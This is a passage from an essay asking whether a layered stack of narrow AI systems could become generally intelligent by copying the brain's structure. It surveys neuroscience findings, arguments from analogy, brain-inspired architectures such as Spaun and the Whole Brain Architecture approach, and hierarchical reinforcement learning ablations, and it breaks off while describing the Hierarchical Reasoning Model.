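Recordings from single neurons show brain activity in more detail than scans do. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task and recorded from 279 brain areas. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, sometimes so faint that the mouse had to guess, and the mouse turned a wheel to indicate which side. For long stretches the patch appeared more often on one side, so a mouse could improve its guesses by remembering recent trials.

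If the brain were a strict stack, signals related to the decision would be concentrated in a few areas and would reach the others as simple commands. Signals about the patch did appear first and briefly in visual areas, but activity related to the coming movement and responses to the reward appeared almost everywhere. These areas may not all help to decide, because a movement affects posture, breathing and sensation, and an area may only be receiving information about the movement. Turning a wheel also requires far less than general intelligence, so the map is better evidence about how widely information travels than about where ability comes from.

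In 2023, Mototaka Suzuki, Cyriel Pennartz and Jaan Aru proposed the shallow brain hypothesis, arguing from anatomy that the brain is not a strict hierarchy. Diagrams of the cortex usually show signals passing from simple sensory areas to more complex ones and then down to the muscles. Suzuki and colleagues point out that cortical areas at every level also exchange signals directly with structures below the cortex. For instance, the first visual area sends output straight to a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes, bypassing higher areas. They conclude that the brain combines a fairly shallow hierarchy with many loops working in parallel.

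The hypothesis challenges the deep hierarchy in theories of perception and in artificial neural networks, but the argument also applies to the dinner robot, whose top layer can influence the motors only through the middle one. In the brain, areas at every level have their own routes to the structures that control behaviour. This is more like Brooks's robot Allen, whose layers all receive input directly from the sensors. The hypothesis allows for levels of control, but it implies that a single chain, with each layer connected only to its neighbours, is a poor description of the brain.

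### One cortex, many jobs

The remaining candidate for the source of general ability is a method of learning. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued in 1978 that much the same basic circuit repeats throughout the neocortex, and that an area's connections determine whether it handles sight, hearing or movement. If he was right, giving an area new inputs early in life should change its function.

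Mriganka Sur's laboratory operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eye reached the auditory cortex. In 2000 the researchers reported that cells there responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, although the cells were arranged in a less orderly way. In a companion experiment, ferrets with one rewired hemisphere learned to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, which was placed so that the normal hemisphere processed it. When a light later appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could process it, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light. Their vision through the auditory cortex was blurrier than normal.

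In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to spoken sentences, and Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2011 that it responds more to meaningful sentences than to degraded speech. Amir Amedi and colleagues had already found that magnetic pulses over this region caused blind people to make errors when supplying a verb for a noun. The pulses did not have this effect in sighted people, so the region seems to contribute to language in blind people.

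Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed many of the classic cases in 2023 and argue that none of them shows real reorganisation, in which an area takes on a kind of processing unrelated to its original function. They attribute part of the confusion to maps that label each spot with whatever activates it most. A spot labelled "index finger" also responds weakly to the middle finger. If the index finger is lost, that weak response becomes the strongest, so the label changes even if the circuit has hardly changed. In their view, injury and practice strengthen abilities that an area already had, and the brain's inherited structure limits what those abilities can be, even in infancy.

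Their argument is most convincing for the fingers and the ferrets. It fits the ferrets because sight and hearing both involve finding patterns in a stream of sensory signals. Language in the visual cortex is harder to explain this way, because the region would have to have been able to contribute to language all along.

Both views are awkward for the layered stack, though, because they imply that a brain area is not narrow, whether it can learn an unrelated job or had the capacity for a second one from the start.

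Neither side can treat areas as interchangeable. The rats that lost their motor cortex before training never learned the timed lever presses, even though the rest of their cortex was intact. Mountcastle's supporters can reply that no other area had the right connections. If so, the learning depends on those connections as well as on a learning rule.

### The brain as a universal learner

In the essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell uses this evidence to make an argument about AI, contrasting two views of the mind. On the evolved modularity view of Cosmides and Tooby, evolution gave the mind many specialised programs. On the universal learning view, people are born with a learning system, a reward system, a rough overall architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and they learn nearly everything else. On this view, adults have specialised brain areas because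 general-purpose tissue has acquired particular skills through learning.

Besides the ferrets, Cannell cites blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show that they rely heavily on what would normally be visual cortex. Cannell also cites a device that gives blind people a crude form of vision through signals on the tongue. Makin and Krakauer's objections also apply to such cases.

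Cannell also argues from how little information the genome can hold. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and at two bits a letter it can hold about 6.2 billion bits, or one bit for every 16,000 connections. It therefore cannot specify the connections one by one. But a short genetic instruction to attend to face-like shapes, followed by ordinary learning, might be enough to produce a specialist such as a face recogniser. Cannell concedes that considerations of this kind are difficult to quantify.

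Cannell also cited the success of deep learning as support, because simple learning methods could master vision, speech and video games without built-in modules for each. That argument has grown stronger as single models have become competent in many more fields. However, this success shows only that general learning can work in a machine, not how the brain does it.

In Cannell's account, the brain still has parts with different functions. The hippocampus stores memories, the amygdala and related areas judge what is valuable, and the basal ganglia route information between areas of cortex much as a processor controls a computer. Each part contributes something different to learning and action in general, and none specialises in a narrow skill such as chopping onions. The whole system develops those skills later. On this view, a stack of finished narrow AIs would have something like an adult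 brain's skills but lack the means by which the brain acquired them.

### Monkeys that reuse parts of a task

Even a good learner would waste effort by learning every task separately. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that the brain builds tasks from reusable parts in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*. Two monkeys saw a shape between a rabbit and a letter T, in a colour between red and green, and answered by looking towards one of four corners.

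| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shape task | Rabbit or T | Upper left or lower right |
| Colour task | Red or green | Upper right or lower left |
| Combined task | Red or green | Upper left or lower right |

The combined task uses the judgement from the colour task and the eye movements from the shape task. To test whether the brain reused the same patterns of neural activity, the researchers trained a program to read the colour from activity during the colour task, then applied it to the combined task. It still worked, even though the monkeys were answering with different eye movements. A program trained to read eye movements during the shape task also worked on the combined task. In the combined task, the shared colour pattern appeared about 63 milliseconds before the shared movement pattern and predicted it from trial to trial.

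The monkeys got no cue when the task changed, so they had to infer this from their rewards. As the neural signs of the combined task grew stronger, the colour pattern became clearer and the irrelevant shape pattern faded. The brain's estimate of the current task therefore seems to act as a router, strengthening some parts and suppressing others. This estimate keeps adjusting as evidence comes in. The changes were modest. The program's accuracy at reading colour rose from 64% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%.

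The shared colour pattern was clearest in the prefrontal cortex and weaker in parietal and visual areas. The researchers found no significant sharing in the striatum. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that the brain benefits from both shared patterns, which let learning carry over between tasks, and separate ones, which prevent interference. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports a similar result for holding sounds in memory. In one frontal area, performance was better when the patterns overlapped more.

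This is the closest that recordings have come to showing a brain combine existing parts to do something new, but these monkeys had trained on all three tasks for months, so the combination was not new to them. The two kinds of judgement and two pairs of corners allow a fourth task, judging shape and answering with the upper right or lower left corner. A monkey that did this correctly at once would have shown real transfer, but the experiment did not include this task.

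People can do something similar. *Cognitive Control* describes experiments in which people can answer correctly on the first trial when familiar stimuli, rules and responses are combined in ways they have never met. Programs that decode the parts of a task from prefrontal activity also work across familiar and new combinations. But neither the monkeys nor the people in these experiments had to learn a new part, as they would with the pressure cooker's locking lid.

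## Using the brain as a blueprint: the argument and the systems built on it

Supporters of the layered stack argue by analogy with the brain that a machine with similar layers would be generally intelligent. Scientists get many good ideas from such arguments, but nobody has found a general rule for telling when the conclusion follows.

### Likenesses and differences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, lays out these arguments in a table that Mary Hesse introduced in 1966. One column describes a familiar system and the other describes the system in question. The last row contains the feature that the argument carries across. For the stack, the table looks like this:

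| | Human brain | Stack of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Movement has several levels of control | Movement has a layer beneath two others |
| Likeness | Lower levels can work without higher ones | Lower layers can work without higher ones |
| Likeness | Higher levels leave the details to lower ones | Higher layers send down subgoals |
| Likeness | Levels receive different information | Layers receive different information |
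| Difference | The parts develop together | Engineers build the parts separately |
| Difference | The parts learn together, and some train others | Each part finishes its training before assembly |
| Difference | Signals run up, down and in loops at every level | Signals pass only between neighbouring layers |
| Difference | Many parts serve a wide range of tasks | Each part performs one kind of task |
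| Inference | Generally intelligent | Generally intelligent? |

Counting the rows is not enough, because a likeness can be irrelevant. In one of Bartha's examples, "is the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

Hesse therefore looked at the relations within each column. She required the known similarities to cause the inferred feature, or at least to be causally related to it. Bartha thinks this is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too, without knowing how the properties were connected. Bartha instead requires some clear connection between the known similarities and the inferred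 feature in the familiar system, and no critical difference that would break that connection in the other system.

The brain's layers clearly help it control a body, but it is much less clear that they make it generally intelligent, which is a problem for the argument for the stack. A trout has the same main brain divisions as a person, and so roughly the layout the argument relies on, but it is not generally intelligent. And the patient EVR kept a high IQ after damage to the supposed top layer.

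Supporters could find a reply in Kralik's *Architectural Design of Mind and Brain from an Evolutionary Perspective*, which models the human brain as nine levels of control, from instinct at the bottom to abstract reasoning near the top. The cortex that people's ancestors gained would have supported greater abstraction, longer planning horizons and nested subgoals. If so, people may be more versatile than trout because they have more layers. But Kralik also notes that the new areas of cortex mostly resembled the old ones, which fits equally well with Cannell's view that the cortex is one general learner and people have more of it. Each of Kralik's levels is also a complete circuit that perceives, decides and acts, so the brain he describes is a poor model for a stack in which only the bottom layer can move anything.

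The differences in the table matter more for some conclusions than for others. In Hesse's example of a fatal difference, physicists modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid until they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Bartha replies that a difference is essential only relative to the conclusion someone wants to draw. It may not matter for keeping a robot upright that engineers trained its layers separately, but it probably matters for learning to use a pressure cooker, because in rats the motor cortex has to train the circuits below it before they can perform a new skill.

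A closer likeness can weaken an argument from analogy. Bartha describes a comparison between Mars and the frozen lakes of Antarctica, where microbes live. Mars today resembles those lakes more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the warmer planet was more likely to support life, because cold hinders life. Some features of the brain may be hindrances too. For example, a robot with signals as slow as those in human nerves would be more like a person but would drop knives more often.

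### Three conclusions to draw from the brain

The safest conclusion to draw from the brain is that a physical system can be generally intelligent. The brain is one such system, so this conclusion hardly needs an analogy between brains and AI. But it supports every design equally, including a single large network with no layers of control.

A more useful conclusion is that the brain can narrow the search for a design, and Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, relies mainly on this conclusion. There are too many ways to combine learning methods to try them all. The brain is a combination that works, so engineers should look for similar designs.

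A hypothetical example shows how much anatomy could narrow the search. Suppose a system has 20 components, and each may or may not send signals to each of the other 19. There are then 380 possible connections and 2³⁸⁰, or about 2.5 × 10¹¹⁴, possible wiring diagrams. If anatomy settles 300 of the connections, 80 remain open and the number of diagrams falls to 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A computer testing a trillion diagrams a second would still need about 38,000 years to test them all. The count also covers only the wiring, not what each component computes.

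The saving also depends on whether engineers can use the parts they have to find a good design similar to the brain's. That was a reasonable bet in 2021, but the case for it is weaker now that large language models, which do not follow the brain's layout, have become the most general AI systems available. Yamakawa allowed for other routes and presented a brain-like system as one milestone that researchers could agree on.

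The case for the stack needs a much stronger conclusion, that copying the brain's broad layout is enough to produce general intelligence. In *Failure by Analogy* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks this kind of reasoning. He gives the example of an alchemist who puts a yellow lemon glaze on lead because gold is yellow, which doesn't turn the lead into gold. Similarly, inventors built machines that flapped their wings like birds but did not fly. The Wright brothers also studied birds, but they could have explained their aircraft to someone who had never seen a bird. As the plane moves forward, its wings push air down, and this produces lift.

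Yudkowsky's test is whether the designers of an AI can explain, without mentioning the brain, why it would work. Supporters of the stack can do this for some of its advantages. A layer that makes one decision for every ten steps has fewer decisions to learn, and a fast controller under a slow one can catch a slipping knife. These advantages suggest quicker learning and better control. But the explanations of how a stack could become general all require a part that learns new skills or combines old ones in new ways, and that ability need not come from the layered layout.

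In another example, Yudkowsky wrote that the artificial neural networks of the time resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and that their web of connections might have nothing to do with the brain's performance. Neural networks have since become the basis of the most capable AI systems. Their success shows that a poor argument from the brain can suggest the right thing to build. It doesn't make the argument valid, because engineers also needed better training methods, better architectures and far more computing power, and they judged the results by testing them. Franklin ended his own analogy with "Let the experiment be made," treating it as a suggestion to test.

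### Which features to copy

The neuroscientist David Marr held that understanding an information-processing system takes three levels of description at once. JST's *計算脳科学*, an overview of computational neuroscience from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, lists them as computational theory, representation and algorithm, and hardware. Adding up a grocery bill is a simple example:

- **Computational theory:** what the system works out and why. Here it is the total, because that is what the customer owes.
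- **Representation and algorithm:** how it does so. A shopper might write the prices in decimal digits, add them column by column and carry the tens.
- **Hardware:** what carries out the procedure, such as a pencil, a set of cogs or a chip.

The brain's broad layout is not a full description at any of these levels. It shows which parts exist and which ones exchange signals, much as an organisation chart shows who reports to whom but not what the company makes or how to make it. An engineer who copies the layout still has to supply the purpose of each part and the procedure it follows.

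In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues for copying the brain's main algorithms and ways of storing information, but not its hardware. He cites accounts of a cluster of about thirty neurons in crustaceans that produces a rhythm. Researchers have its complete wiring diagram and still cannot fully explain how it works after decades of study, but an engineer can produce a rhythm with a single line of code.

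Byrnes's other main example is an electronic circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson produced in 1996 by simulated evolution. The circuit worked in ways no engineer would have planned, and it ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Evolved mechanisms can be hopelessly tangled, but Byrnes thinks that what they usefully do must be fairly simple, because a brain helps an animal survive by exploiting regularities in its surroundings.

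Byrnes admits that this is an intuition. It is strongest for the neocortex, which Byrnes sees as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns, predicting and choosing rewarding actions. It is weaker for the brainstem and hypothalamus. An instinct there might have helped people's ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, so it survived without having a tidy purpose that a programmer could copy.

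The layout still has a role in this account. Replying to readers, Byrnes adds that human intelligence also needs a great deal of cortex, suitable initial connections between its regions, and signals from older brain structures, for example to mark speech as worth attention. But here the layout is a starting point for a general learner, which a stack of finished narrow systems lacks.

Brain emulation is the opposite extreme from copying only the brain's layout. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* explains that researchers in this field want a model to behave as it does for the same reasons a real brain does. Yudkowsky accepts that conclusions may carry over between two systems that are nearly identical inside. An engineer can therefore reasonably rely on either a very detailed copy or an understanding of what the brain does that makes a copy unnecessary, but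 copying only the layout provides neither.

### Matching circuits to software

The whole brain architecture approach is the most systematic attempt to use the brain as a blueprint. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit led by Yamakawa, has promoted it since 2015. Its central hypothesis, which is close to the case for the stack, is that the brain combines several learning devices with well-defined functions, so engineers can build a human-like AGI by imitating each device and connecting them as the brain does.

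Few people know enough neuroscience and software engineering to do this alone, so neuroscientists prepare a brain reference architecture and programmers build software from it. The reference architecture contains two diagrams. The brain information flow maps the brain's circuits and the connections between them, and the hypothetical component diagram proposes a function for each circuit and connection. The smallest unit in the brain information flow is a group of neurons of one type in one region. The software represents each group's output as a single variable, which may be a list of numbers.

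Yamakawa illustrates the matching with the basal ganglia, using a well-known theory of how they learn from reward. In actor-critic learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good each situation is. After every action the system calculates an error:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward, *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) are the critic's values for the old and new situations, and *γ* is the discount factor. Suppose the dinner robot values its situation at 5, adds salt, receives a reward of 2 and values the new situation at 4. With *γ* = 0.9, the error is 2 + 0.9 × 4 − 5 = 0.6. The result was slightly better than expected, so the robot becomes a little more likely to add salt in similar situations.

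| In the brain | In the software |
|---|---|
| One part of the striatum | The component that estimates the value of each action |
| A group of dopamine neurons in the midbrain | The component that calculates the error |
| The fibres that carry dopamine signals | The connection that carries *δ* |

A programmer could build this without knowing any anatomy. But the basal ganglia are an unusually easy case, because neuroscientists already had a theory of what they compute. Yamakawa notes that such theories exist for only a few regions. For other regions, designers start with the region's wiring and overall job, list as many ways as they can of dividing that job among its circuits, and reject those that contradict known findings.

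There is often more than one plausible way to divide the brain into components. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) warns that there is "little guarantee" that a component diagram is true of the brain, and the initiative accepts diagrams that contradict one another. The anatomical data come mainly from humans for the neocortex and largely from rodents for the structures below it. The blueprint therefore combines measurements from several species with educated guesses about function.

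Yamakawa, the leading advocate of using the brain as a blueprint, also concedes that references to whole regions such as the neocortex, hippocampus or cerebellum are "too weak to recreate cognitive-behavioral functions of the brain". This counts directly against the stack, because its three layers for movement, short-term decisions and long-term goals are an even coarser guide.

The finer blueprint does not produce generality by itself either. Each component diagram serves a particular task, and Yamakawa admits that software built from it has difficulty with other tasks. The plan is to merge components. If one team builds software for chopping and another builds software for recipes, both may include a component for the same circuit in the striatum. The shared map shows that the two components correspond, so the teams can keep the more faithful one or design a new one that does both jobs.

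This would be an advantage over ten thousand unrelated specialists, whose designers could not easily see what the specialists had in common. But even when designers know that two components belong together, somebody still has to find one mechanism that does the work of both. If people have to do that for every new task, the generality still comes from them rather than from the system.

### Progress by 2026

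Yamakawa's roadmap has four milestones: a wiring map of almost the whole brain, a functional diagram of almost the whole brain, integrated software that covers it, and a virtual environment in which researchers can run and improve that software. Yamakawa accepts that something may still be missing once all the known parts are working together, but expects it to become obvious then. The University of Tokyo's *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化* (2021), a press release on the roadmap, adds that the later stages will consist mainly of combining and tuning modules from separate projects.

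The initiative has made the most progress on the map. The April 2024 revision of its design guide describes a data set that covers the entire brain. But *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa, 2024) still describes full coverage as a goal that would require automatic extraction from the scientific literature. The initiative most likely has a first version that lacks much of the detail.

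*Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*, an entry in the KAKEN database of Japanese research grants, describes how Yamakawa's group used large language models to help extract data from about 250 papers. Its fiscal 2023 report lists software for several brain structures as future work. The grant provides ¥74 million over almost five years, which is tiny by AI companies' standards, so slow progress may be partly due to a lack of money.

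Researchers have used the method to design models of single regions or abilities. *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021) covers the hippocampus and its neighbours, which help with memory and navigation. *Brain-inspired probabilistic generative model for double articulation analysis of spoken language* (2022) covers how people divide a stream of speech into sounds and words, and proposes brain regions that might do this. A related project, *A whole brain probabilistic generative model*, aims to connect such modules so they can learn as a whole. That would remove one of the main differences between the brain and a stack of separately trained parts.

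Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)*, write that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems". They propose a framework in which programmers can build each component from realistic spiking neurons or from a simpler artificial network. The framework would test how well the software performs tasks, matches recorded brain activity and agrees with the brain's anatomy. It would also simulate lesions, a demanding test because software with the right structure should fail in the same ways as a damaged brain.

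The initiative was still active in April 2026, when *WBAI Incentive Award 2026* (Yamakawa, 2026) invited nominations for a prize in brain-inspired AGI and mentioned a symposium planned for later that year. After more than a decade, the approach has produced a detailed method, a growing database and models of individual parts. These results do not yet test the claim about generality, because that would require the integrated software of the third milestone.

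### Spaun, a working brain model with eight tasks

Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo built Spaun, a complete but much smaller model, in 2012. It has about 2.5 million simulated neurons that communicate in spikes, as real neurons do. Its input is images of 28 by 28 pixels, and it draws its answers with a simulated arm. Groups of neurons stand for visual areas, motor areas and working memory in the frontal cortex. A model of the basal ganglia selects the next action, and a model of the thalamus routes information accordingly.

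Spaun could perform eight tasks:

- copy the style of a handwritten digit
- recognise a digit
- learn which of three options pays best
- repeat a list of digits
- count silently
- answer questions about a list
- work out a rule from examples of strings of digits
- complete a pattern similar to those in Raven's matrices

An experimenter showed Spaun a code for the task and then the problem, and it switched between tasks without any change to the model. It also made some human-like mistakes, such as recalling the middle items in a list less accurately than the first and last.

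This is good evidence that a brain-like arrangement of parts can be more versatile than a collection of separate programs. Spaun uses the same visual system and working memory for different tasks, rather than a separate specialist for each of the eight. Its model basal ganglia recombine these parts much as the monkeys' brains reused their representation of colour.

Spaun could perform only those eight tasks. Eliasmith and colleagues had worked out most of its connections in advance so that each part would compute a function they had chosen. The model adjusted some connections as it learned which option brought the most reward, but they acknowledged that it could not learn an entirely new task. If a ninth task had needed a new operation, they would have had to design and add that operation themselves.

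Spaun 2.0, Xuan Choo's successor to Spaun, has about 6.6 million neurons. It can follow instructions that an experimenter presents as a series of symbols, which lets it combine familiar operations in ways that were not wired in. This is a step towards the robot that changes its behaviour when its owner tells it to lock the lid before turning on the heat. But Spaun 2.0 cannot invent new operations.

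Spaun's makers wanted to explain how neurons could produce behaviour, and Yamakawa notes that observers do not count Nengo, the software project behind it, as an explicit attempt at general intelligence. It would therefore be unfair to call Spaun a failed AGI, but its results are still relevant to the layered stack. Spaun copied the brain's layout and some of its hardware, while people supplied the algorithms, and it had about as much generality as they had built into it.

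### The common model of cognition

Other designers copy the mind's functions more than the brain's anatomy. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom compared three long-running computer models of human thought, Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, and described the features the models shared. The result, now known as the common model of cognition, has five main components: perception, movement, working memory, and separate long-term memories for facts and for skills. About every 50 milliseconds, the skill memory selects one action, which usually changes the contents of working memory.

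The common model has no module for long-term goals. Laird and colleagues hold that planning and other complex behaviour emerge from long sequences of these short cycles, as the five components work on the system's knowledge. To plan Friday's dinner, such a system would spend many cycles retrieving facts about the guests, comparing menus and storing a decision, using the same components it would use for arithmetic. If they are right, a mind can pursue a goal that is days away without a separate layer for long-term planning.

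In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the common model against brain scans of 200 people who had performed seven kinds of task. They matched each component to a brain region and calculated how well the model's connections explained how activity in one region influenced another. They did the same for six rival designs, three hierarchies and three with a central hub. The common model fitted the data much better than any rival, for each kind of task and for all of them together.

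This is evidence against describing the whole brain as a simple chain of command. The evidence is limited, because the comparison involved only a handful of large regions and the best of seven simple models can still be wrong. Kralik, writing as part of this effort, thinks a standard model needs several levels of control to be accurate. The model is also a description rather than a program, so it has no test scores of its own. Programmers have developed Soar and ACT-R for decades and often write much of the systems' task knowledge by hand.

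### LeCun's modular architecture

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed a machine with six modules, some of which he compares to brain regions. A perception module estimates the state of the surroundings. A world model predicts what would happen after each possible action, a cost module scores the predicted results, and an actor searches for actions with a low cost. A short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the current task.

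In a hierarchical version of this design, the upper levels predict further ahead in less detail and set subgoals for the levels below. If a robot had to make dinner on Friday, the top level would predict that buying groceries on Thursday leads to a stew, but not how the robot's fingers will grip the bag. No prominent researcher has proposed a design closer to the layered stack.

LeCun's architecture differs from a stack of narrow AIs in two ways. He designed the modules so that errors can pass back through them, which allows the whole system to learn together from the final result (end-to-end training). He also proposed a single world model that the configurator adjusts to each situation, whereas separate narrow systems would have no shared model. What the machine learns about heat from a saucepan could then be used with a pressure cooker.

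LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to divide an unfamiliar task into subgoals. This is the routing problem again, and the design's generality depends most on solving it.

Meta, where LeCun then worked, tested part of the idea in 2025 with a system called V-JEPA 2. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. The system transferred what it had learned to new laboratories and unfamiliar objects, planning the movements of robot arms that picked up and placed the objects in 65–80% of attempts. However, the experimenters supplied pictures of the intermediate steps for the longer tasks, so people did the work intended for the upper layer. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to develop world models at a new company.

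Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues, in *Designing a brain-like AGI architecture that acquires control programs*, propose a router that learns. Their design centres on a set of action rules, modelled on the prefrontal cortex, that controls how information moves between the other components, including a store for subgoals and memories for facts and events. The system would learn the rules by trial and error, so in principle it could learn to route problems its designers had not foreseen. Ichisugi and colleagues report that the individual techniques work, and they expect to be able to combine them.

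All these designs change many things at once, so even if one succeeded, it would be unclear whether the layers were responsible. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model takes little more from the brain than its use of fast and slow time scales, so experimenters can remove that feature and measure the difference.

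## Experiments that remove the layers

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system. It resembles a lesion study, except that an engineer can retrain the whole system without that part, repeat the experiment many times, and put something simpler in its place. The natural replacement for a layered learner is a flat one.

The comparison is fair only if both learners get the same number of attempts or training examples, have similar numbers of parameters, and use similar amounts of computation. Matching parameters does not always match computation. A network that passes its output back through itself ten times has no more parameters than one that runs once, but it does about ten times as much arithmetic. If a layered system wins while doing ten times the arithmetic, the extra arithmetic alone may explain the win.

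### Four tasks that defeated flat learners

By 2019 layered learners could solve several simulated robot tasks on which flat learners made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to find out why. Their robot was a simple four-legged walker, the "ant", and it had four tasks:

- **AntMaze:** walk to the far end of a U-shaped corridor
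- **AntPush:** push a large block aside to reach a target
- **AntBlock:** push a small block to a target
- **AntBlockMaze:** push a small block to a target in a maze

In the best layered learner, the upper level chose a position for the robot to reach, and the lower level had ten steps to get there by turning the leg joints. Another layered learner had five lower-level policies, and its upper level chose which one to run. Each learner trained for 10 million steps, and the results are averages of five runs.

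The theory of layered learning offers several explanations for such a large gap. Nachum and colleagues sorted them into four hypotheses and tested each one:

| Hypothesis | Why layers would help the ant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training over longer spans | The upper level makes one decision every ten steps, so news of a success passes back through fewer decisions | It helps, but a flat learner can get the same benefit |
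| Exploring over longer spans | One random choice commits the robot to ten steps in the same direction | It helps, and it helps flat learners too |
| Training on meaningful actions | The value of "two metres left" is easier to learn than the value of a twist in one joint | Negligible |
| Exploring with meaningful actions | Random positions take the robot to new places, while random twists make it twitch | It helps, and it helps flat learners too |

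The ten-step interval affected both training and exploration, so the researchers varied it separately for each. Any interval longer than one step was enough in training, while longer intervals tended to help exploration on the three tasks with blocks. But even a robot that received a new target position at every step made some progress, whereas the flat learners had made almost none. The length of the interval therefore accounted for only part of the gap.

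### A flat learner with a layered learner's experience

The most informative test used a "shadow" agent, a flat learner that trained alongside a layered one. It took 70% of its training data from its own practice and 30% from the layered agent's. The shadow agent still had to learn about individual joint movements, so it should have done badly if layers mainly make lessons easier to learn, but well if they mainly bring the robot to places where there is something to learn.

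It did about as well as the layered agent on three tasks and slightly worse on AntMaze, provided it used multi-step rewards. This means adding up the rewards from several steps before revising the estimate of a decision, so each update carries information about a success back several decisions. Three steps worked best. Multi-step rewards alone were not enough for the ordinary flat learner, so the borrowed experience was essential.

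The shadow agent still depended on a layered agent to explore for it. Nachum and colleagues therefore designed two flat learners that explore on their own. In Explore & Exploit, one flat policy learns to earn rewards and another learns to reach randomly chosen positions. The robot switches between them at random every few steps, using the exploring policy 20% of the time. In Switching Ensemble, five flat policies all learn to earn rewards, and the robot switches among them at random. No upper level directs either system. Explore & Exploit matched the layered learner on every task except AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble matched it on every task except AntPush.

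These flat learners took the same 10 million steps as the layered learner and updated their networks half as often, so they had no training advantage. An earlier study by Nicholas Jong and colleagues in 2008 reached a similar conclusion with much simpler tasks. It found that better exploration was a key benefit of ready-made skills, and that most of the other gains came from storing past experience and learning from it again, which a flat learner can also do.

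Performance fell when Nachum and colleagues merged the networks for the upper and lower levels into one network with two outputs. It also fell when they merged the separate policies of the flat methods. Separate networks therefore seem to help even when none of them directs another, which supports modules more than layers.

The experiments do not show whether layers help with new tasks. Each learner was tested on the same task it had practised, and Nachum and colleagues note that they did not evaluate transfer. In theory, some of the largest gains should come from transfer, because a learner could reuse "walk to this position" in a building it has never seen. The researchers also told the layered learners and Explore & Exploit to use positions as goals, whereas a household robot would have to discover for itself which goals are useful in a kitchen.

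### Flat agents in long games

In April 2019 OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 without a separate layer for strategy. Each of the five players on its team ran a copy of the same network, which had a memory and chose one action at a time, roughly 20,000 times a match. Some researchers had expected long tasks to require layers. Dota 2 was a good test of this because a match lasts about 45 minutes and a decision in the first few minutes can affect the result.

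OpenAI Five needed about 45,000 years of simulated play to get that good, so a layered system might still learn with less. It also had help from rules that programmers wrote for some decisions, such as which items to buy, and from small rewards for intermediate successes, such as collecting gold.

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, needed far less practice. It learns to predict the results of its actions and trains a single flat policy on sequences that its own model generates. It was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without recordings of human players or a planned series of lessons. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make tools, find iron, smelt it and dig deep underground. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned from recordings instead of practising in the game. It also collected diamonds, which took more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions,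 but it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

DreamerV3 received a reward for each of twelve milestones, from the first log to the iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. These milestones partly served as subgoals. A flat learner can therefore manage a long task, but people may still have to divide the task up for it. In the dinner robot, the top layer is supposed to do this.

### A small network with a planner and a worker

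Wang, Li and colleagues revived the argument for layers in June 2025 with *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. They based their model (HRM) on the idea that higher areas of the brain work slowly and guide faster areas below them. It has only 27 million parameters, divided mainly between a slow module for planning and a fast module for detailed work.

Each module has a state, a large set of numbers that it revises as it works. If *w* is the worker's state, *p* is the planner's state and *x* is the puzzle, the updates at step *i* are

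*w*ᵢ = *f*(*w*ᵢ₋₁, *p*ᵢ₋₁, *x*)

*p*ᵢ = *g*(*p*ᵢ₋₁, *w*ᵢ) if *i* is a multiple of *T*, and otherwise *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ₋₁

Here *f* and *g* are the two networks. The worker revises its state at every step, using its previous state, the planner's state and the puzzle. The planner revises its state only after the worker has taken *T* steps, using the worker's latest state. After the last step, a small output network turns the planner's state into an answer.

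With *T* = 2 and four steps in all, the worker updates four times and the planner twice, at steps 2 and 4. An outer loop can then send both states through the same process again, for up to 16 rounds. During training, HRM compares its answer with the correct one and adjusts its parameters after every round.

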